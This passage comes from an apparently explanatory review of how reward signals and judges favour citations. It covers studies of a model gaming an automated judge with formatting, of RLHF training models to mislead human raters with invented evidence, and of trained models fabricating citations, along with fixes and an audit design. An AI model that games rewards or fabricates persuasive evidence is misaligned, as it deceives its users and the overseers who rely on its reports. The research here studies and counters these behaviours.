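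Automated judges can cause the same problem when they supply the reward. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy on a test of factual questions seemed to jump from about 5% to 95% during training. Only 6.7% of the answers that the judge marked correct contained the right answer. The model had learned to use headings, bullet points, bold text and a label reading "Key context:". Training went normally for the other models and reward combinations in the project.

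### Learning to convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One of their reward models was trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The team then gave 35 people, with access to the passage, three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right.

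Training raised human approval of the model's answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. They used the full three minutes in both cases, so they hadn't simply become careless.

The model's evidence was part of the reason. The model made up evidence before training too, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and after training it was more convincing. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The person judging the answer wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

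Wen and colleagues also trained a model on actual correctness instead of predicted approval. It became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The approval reward, rather than training in general, is therefore a likely cause of the misleading answers. The model is now very old, and its evidence consisted of quotations and statistics, not links. But the experiment shows that a reward based on human votes can make unsupported evidence more persuasive without anyone intending it.

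### Fabricated citations before and after training

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for a similar pattern in released models. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to encourage. The study uses 900 questions about US federal court cases, academic papers and medical research. A third concern well-known works, a third concern real but obscure ones, and a third have no correct citation. Naboulsi published the predictions and planned analysis before running any of the models.

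The main comparison covers twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training) from three open-weight families. Each family has four: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), the model after preference optimisation (learning from preference labels), and the final release. Software looked up the cited works in databases, and an automated judge searched the web for most of the works the software couldn't confirm. An answer with at least one fake citation counted as fabricating, and an answer with no citations counted as honest.

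On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final releases. The table covers all questions and prompts, and its last column is a rough calculation from the published rates.

| Model family | Answers with any citation, base → final | Answers with a fabricated citation, base → final | Fabrication among answers that cite, base → final |
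|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21% → 80% | 9% → 53% | 44% → 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 19% → 84% | 9% → 41% | 48% → 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5% → 76% | 3% → 49% | 62% → 63% |

Base models rarely fabricated citations because they rarely cited anything. In two of the three model families, answers with citations were about as likely to include a fabricated one before training as after. Training mostly made these models cite more often and did not teach them which sources exist.

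Preference labels can't directly explain most of the increase. Between 60% and 68% of it, depending on the family, had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation then added 12 to 16 percentage points, which is the most that the labels could have contributed directly, and the last stage added almost nothing. The example answers used for fine-tuning may also reflect what people like, however. Naboulsi doesn't report who or what labelled the preference data.

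The study's strongest result is that requesting at least two academic citations in the prompt raised fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7% in the trained checkpoints but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. Those changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. Requesting a long, detailed answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length isn't the main explanation.

Adding three more checkpoints later shrank the difference to 41.5 points, mainly because one new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, responded like a trained one, with its fabrication rate rising from 47.8% to 71.7%. The three original base models had mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, which looks more like a failure to follow instructions than honesty.

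### A preference model without preferences

Naboulsi also built a simple model to show that a careless evaluator would reward this behaviour. The model used the number of citations, whether they were in a standard format, and whether their authors and venues looked plausible, but not whether the cited works existed. After training on answers from the Tülu models, it ranked the final OLMo release above the OLMo base model in 86% of pairs.

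That figure doesn't measure human preferences. The training set had 14,400 answers, half from base models and half from trained ones, and the labels seem to have shown only which kind of model wrote each answer. The paper mentions no human votes. In effect, the model learned to tell trained models' answers from base models' answers in one family, and then did the same in another.

It did so almost entirely by counting citations. The final OLMo model averaged 1.31 citations per answer and the base model 0.09. In the 904 pairs where both answers had the same number of citations, the preference for the trained model fell to 51.6%, and 856 of the pairs were ties. So a reward that rose with the number of citations would favour the models that fabricate more, as one would expect. The result does not show whether any real reward model favours answers with more citations.

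### Reasons to doubt the reward-hacking explanation

Naboulsi's main registered prediction was that, if fabrication were a way to earn reward, it would rise fastest on obscure works, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it. Instead, fabrication rose about equally on obscure and well-known works. The odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast per stage for obscure works, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.21. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimate was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly opposite to the prediction.

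This is evidence against the idea that models learn to fabricate strategically when they are stuck. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they learn to cite more on all questions, whether or not they know a source. A reward that added the same amount for every citation, as in the toy example, could produce that habit.

Plain instruction-following explains the prompt experiment at least as well. A model that has learned to follow instructions but can't look anything up will try to supply two citations when asked for two, and will invent them if it doesn't remember any. This can happen even if no rater preferred fake citations, and the length comparison can't rule out this explanation.

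Most importantly, nobody both varied the reward during training and measured citations. Naboulsi compared finished checkpoints, which differ in their training examples, methods and data as well as in any reward. Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven", and says that proof would require changing the reward during training. Wen's team and the *BiasReducer* team did change the reward, but neither measured citations.

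The fabrication rates are approximate. One person checked a sample by hand and found that 78% of the citations the software had labeled fabricated really were. The judge also had no label for a real work that doesn't support the claim, so the study can't show whether training increases irrelevant citations. Irrelevant citations matter more for current search systems, whose links usually work.

### Has anyone measured the weight of a citation?

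No published study seems to have measured how much a citation raises an answer's score from a reward model trained on human votes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests for twelve biases in seven reward models and eleven judges that write out their verdicts. One of these biases is "authority bias", a preference for answers with citations or authoritative references regardless of whether they are correct.

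For each bias, Zhou and colleagues started with 500 pairs of answers from a collection with human preference labels and added the misleading feature. They counted only the pairs that a judge had originally got right, to separate bias from ordinary mistakes. In their example of authority bias, an answer claims that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 "according to" an invented book. This tests whether a made-up authority can make a judge prefer a worse answer. It doesn't measure how much a bracketed number or a link would add to a reward model's score. The human labels belong to the test pairs, so they don't show that the reward models were trained on human votes.

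The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make because Search Arena's votes are public. Researchers could train a reward model on them, score each answer with and without its links, and average the difference. Swapping in irrelevant links would show whether the score depends on the links supporting the answer or only on their presence. If irrelevant links also raised the score, researchers could train one chatbot on that reward and another on the same reward with the citation weight removed, then check whether the first cites more pages that don't support its claims.

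## Which changes to labelling reduce the effect?

Hiding citations from both answers is the only change certain to stop raters rewarding them, but it also removes the easiest way to check a claim. When it matters whether the sources support the answer, showing the quoted passage beside each claim is probably the better choice. Nobody seems to have measured the citation effect before and after any of these changes, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as fact-checking. A labelling team could measure the effect with a few thousand comparisons.

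### Hiding citations or making them look alike

Hiding the citations in both answers stops raters from favouring one for having them. WebGPT's developers did this for their Reddit comparison, and Worledge and colleagues did it when they asked people to rate usefulness and fluency. But a phrase such as "according to the BBC" still reveals a source, and deleting it changes the answer.

As Worledge and colleagues note, ratings made with citations hidden don't necessarily measure correctness, because people may not know enough to check the facts. These ratings also contain no information about citations, so a developer who wants well-sourced answers has to reward them some other way. Hiding citations also doesn't correct for raters who prefer answers with more claims, supported or not.

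A milder option is to give both answers the same citation format, as SciArena does. This probably does little to reduce citation bias, since randomising the citation format in Search Arena made no significant difference to votes in the full dataset.

Giving both answers the same number of citations is hard because an answer with ten claims needs more sources than one with three. A team would have to remove supporting citations or add irrelevant ones. It could instead show one marker per sentence that opens all its sources. That would hide strings like "[1,2,3,4,5]", but longer answers would still have more markers. Adjusting for citation count after voting leaves the answers unchanged, but it can also take credit away from better answers.

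### Putting the evidence on the screen

GopherCite's raters almost never accepted a random sentence as support when they could read it next to the answer. Displaying the passage also seems to save time. *SEMQA* (Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of answer from the same language model. One copied facts word for word from the sources and marked each copied phrase, while the other paraphrased them and added numbered citations. Raters took less than half as long per word on the answers with marked quotes, and rated them significantly higher for correctness and for how much the sources helped.

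The saving per answer was smaller than that, because the quoted answers were generally longer. They also scored slightly lower on fluency. This seems avoidable, since quoted answers written by people got almost perfect fluency scores.

Quoting has a bigger drawback when the answer requires reasoning. In one of Worledge and colleagues' examples, someone asks whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The version built from quotes describes each film and director but leaves the reader to work out the answer. In the condensed version, the answer is no, because one director is Argentine and the other British. A labelling screen can avoid this problem by showing the source passage beside the unchanged answer, but raters then have to compare the two themselves, which takes longer.

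A passage can also mislead by leaving out the rest of the page, and a person or an AI has to choose it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of an AI to choose passages. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. They relied on the fact-checker too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only search results and selected quotes, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong.

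On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its own verdicts were right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. With the evidence on screen, the majority vote's accuracy seems to have risen to about 85%, judging by what Jain and colleagues report for all 1,918 sentences. Practice may explain part of that rise, since the unassisted round came first and both rounds drew on the same pool of people.

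As raters became more experienced, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that included the AI's opinion started to do harm. A team that adopts such a display should therefore keep testing it against a plain screen. The task also differed from ordinary labelling, because raters judged one sentence at a time and couldn't choose an answer for its style.

### Asking about support separately

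A team can ask labellers two separate questions, as GopherCite's developers did, about which answer is better and whether a given source supports a given claim, rather than rely on a single overall choice.

The order of the questions may matter, since the experts in Hwang and colleagues' study seemed to give support more weight after assessing the citations. A team that wants preferences to take support into account should ask about support first, while asking for the preference first is better for learning what people like unprompted.

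The wording of the labelling instructions matters too. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a *finite* sum of terms, with a link to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines them as infinite sums. Six AI models judged 624 pairs of claims and sources for relevance and support. They disagreed about relevance on 263 pairs, but about support on only 115. Leung and colleagues blame their own instructions, which defined relevance partly as providing "supporting information". The same overlap would probably confuse human raters.

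The main drawback is time, since checking every citation in two answers takes about eight minutes. Asking about a random sample of claims is faster. Checking two claims from each of 1,000 answers would let the team estimate, to within roughly two percentage points, how often a system's citations support its claims, though it would give little information about any one answer. The team must also decide how much support is enough. GopherCite's strict rule suits factual questions better than requests for advice.

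### Rubrics and checking tools

Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters a clear rubric for citations and tools that show the key passages, because even experts sometimes judge citations by rules of thumb. They also suggest letting automated judges open the cited documents, but they didn't test any of these changes.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on automated judges in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They took 100 pairs of long factual answers and planted one to three errors, such as a wrong date, in one answer of each pair. Their tool splits an answer into separate facts, rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, and searches the web for it. A language model then uses the results to pick the better answer.

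With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the answer without planted errors 63% of the time, and 81% with the tool. A longer prompt that asked it to write its own answer first raised the score to 78% without the tool and 80% with it. The longer prompt alone therefore achieved most of the tool's improvement, at much lower cost. Three human annotators picked the right answer 76.8% of the time when they didn't call a tie. They called ties in 18% of cases, so counting each tie as half right lowers their score to about 72%.

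Giving GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the step-by-step procedure didn't help, and it led to many verdicts in a format the software couldn't read. Current models need much less guidance to use tools than GPT-4o did, so this failure may no longer occur.

The tool sometimes made judgments worse. When one answer rightly refused a dangerous request, the judge sometimes fact-checked both answers and chose the more accurate one over the refusal. On general tasks, the tool lowered agreement with the correct labels by up to about two points.

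Like Arena's fact-checking agents, the tool checks whether claims are true, not whether the cited pages support them.

### Rewards that check citations

A developer can also leave the preference labels as they are and add a separate reward for good citations. *DR Tulu*, an open model that writes long research reports, was trained this way. Its training used questions from Search Arena and other sources, but not Search Arena's votes.

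A language model first extracts the claims from a report and finds the snippets of text cited for each one. It then gives each claim two marks:

- **Support:** 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.
- **Relevance:** 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if not. A claim without a citation gets 1.

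*DR Tulu* calls these marks recall and precision, but its "precision" requires only relevance, so it is more lenient than the measure that Liu and colleagues used. The two marks combine into a claim score, which is 0 if either mark is 0:

claim score = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance)

The citation reward for the whole report is then

0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited sources that exist

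where "exist" means that the source's label matches something the model actually retrieved. For example, suppose that an answer makes four claims and all of them need a citation:

| Claim | Cited snippet | Support | Relevance | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison was born in February 1943 | gives the date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| He was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out | gives only his birth date | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
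| Critics loved the album | describes his garden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He recorded part of it in Bombay | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average claim score is 0.42 and all three cited sources exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.65.

The formula still rewards the mere presence of a citation, as a biased rater would. If all four claims cited the garden page, the answer would get a reward of 0.4, whereas the same answer with no citations would get 0. Deleting the garden citation would leave the reward at 0.65, so an irrelevant citation is treated no worse than a missing one. Multiplying the two parts of the formula instead of adding them would fix this, because an answer with only irrelevant citations would then get 0.

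During reinforcement learning, citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose from 65.3% to 90.5%, and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. The citation reward may have contributed little to these gains. It was one of several rewards, and the developers switched it off in the main run after 650 steps. They also tested continuing training from that point with and without it. The version without it scored 86.7 on the same benchmark, where citation quality makes up half the score, and the version with it scored 86.4. The citation reward may still have helped during the first 650 steps, which the test didn't cover.

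Models can also score well on such a reward by copying their sources word for word, which makes every citation accurate but the report much less useful. During training, a language model keeps updating the criteria that make up *DR Tulu*'s main reward, and it can add one against copying when it detects copying.

### How reliable are the checkers?

A reward like this is only as accurate as the model that checks the citations. Leung and colleagues tested eight models as citation checkers on a long report covering 25 topics. They had altered about 60% of its claims by changing dates, reversing causes and effects, exaggerating numbers and swapping in sources on the wrong subject. Six models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed them all. The cited source was relevant in 79.3% of claim-source pairs but supported the claim in 18.4%.

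A false positive is a bad citation that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a good one that it rejects. The table shows approximate rates for four of the models, mostly calculated from the published accuracy scores.

| Checker | Relevance: false positives | Relevance: false negatives | Support: false positives | Support: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23% | 15% | 14% | 18% |
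| GPT-5-mini | 12% | 14% | 5% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 22% | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 25% | 2% | 47% |

The eight models wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of supported claims. Their overall scores for judging support were statistically indistinguishable, even though the most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. However, the models differed greatly in strictness. GPT-5.4-mini accepted about six times as many unsupported claims as GPT-OSS-120B, which rejected nearly half of the supported ones.

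False positives are the more dangerous error in training, because a model can learn to write claims that the checker wrongly accepts. Suppose a checker accepts 82% of supported claims and 14% of unsupported ones, but 90% of claims that slightly overstate their source. Training would then reward a chatbot more for overstating than for reporting the source accurately, so it would overstate more often. The average false-positive rate would not reveal this. Leung and colleagues found no loophole that large. The eight models together rejected about 86% of even the subtlest alterations. But the study tried 19 kinds of alteration, and a model in training tries far more.

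A false negative withholds reward from a good citation, which slows learning and could teach a model to hedge or cite less. But even GPT-OSS-120B accepted 53% of supported claims and only 2% of unsupported ones, so its verdicts would still push a model towards supported claims.

Leung and colleagues recommend reducing excessive strictness because they consider it the more common error. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, which wrongly rejected about 54 claims and wrongly accepted about 12, but GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected about 21 and wrongly accepted about 71. A team that trains on such verdicts should have people recheck a sample of the accepted citations throughout training, because a loophole would appear there.

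These rates come from a single report with planted errors, and only about 115 of its claims had support. Two of the models in the table, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, also helped propose the correct labels, which may make them look more accurate than they are.

### A randomised audit

A labelling team can find out whether its own raters favour unsupported citations by showing them the same answers with different citations. Hou and colleagues did something similar to automated judges when they damaged reference lists and left the text alone. An audit of human raters could work like this:

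1. Collect pairs of answers to the same question and strip out all the citations.
2. For each claim, find a page that supports it and a page on the same subject that doesn't. Have someone check both.
3. Prepare three versions of every answer with identical text: no citations, correct citations and irrelevant citations. Match the number, position and format of the correct and irrelevant ones, and choose pages of similar age and reputation.
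4. Flip a coin to decide which answer in a pair gets which version.
5. Show the pairs to raters on their usual screen with their usual instructions. No rater should see the same pair twice.

The three contrasts are irrelevant citations against none, correct against irrelevant, and correct against none. Because of the coin flip, if citations make no difference, the answer with irrelevant citations should beat the answer with none 50% of the time, however unequal the two texts are.

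Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of comparisons it needs for each contrast is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the 80% chance, and 0.05 is the gap between 55% and 50%. Smaller effects need far more data. Detecting 52% takes about 4,900 comparisons.

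The 780 votes needed for each contrast don't include ties. If 31% of votes are ties, as in Search Arena's test of Gemini with and without web search, each contrast needs about 1,140 votes, or 3,400 for all three. If each rater judges 20 pairs for a contrast and any two of a rater's results correlate at just 0.05, the number of votes needed nearly doubles, so it's better to have many raters judge a few pairs each.

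A design that looks simpler would keep one answer fixed, vary only the other answer's citations, and compare win rates between two groups of raters. It would need about 1,570 comparisons per group, because both win rates would be uncertain.

The first two contrasts matter most:

| Irrelevant against none | Correct against irrelevant | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| irrelevant wins | about even | Raters reward citations for being there. The team should hide them or check them separately. |
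| irrelevant wins | correct wins | Raters reward both presence and support. Showing passages might reduce the credit for presence. |
| about even | correct wins | Raters reward support. Citations should stay visible. |
| irrelevant loses | correct wins | Raters catch bad citations and penalise them, so visible citations improve the labels. |
| about even | about even | Citations have little effect on these raters, and any correlation in their past votes probably comes from the text. |

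An "about even" result from 780 comparisons does not rule out a small preference, because the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points. A result of 51%, for example, would be compatible with a true win rate of 54%, which could matter on a close leaderboard.

Comparing answers that have correct citations with answers that have none can't show bias by itself, since it is reasonable to prefer an answer with good evidence. But if the correctly cited answers lose, raters may find the citations distracting, which would be a problem with the display.

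The team could then repeat the audit with a remedy in place, such as a labelling screen that shows the cited passages. If answers with irrelevant citations win 55% of the time on the old screen and 50% on the new one, the remedy has worked. Confirming a difference of that size takes about 1,570 comparisons on each screen. The team could also test automated judges and reward models on the same answers at almost no extra cost.

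On a public site, the audit would show wrong sources to people who want real answers. A team should leave out medical, legal and financial questions, and tell users afterwards which citations it changed.
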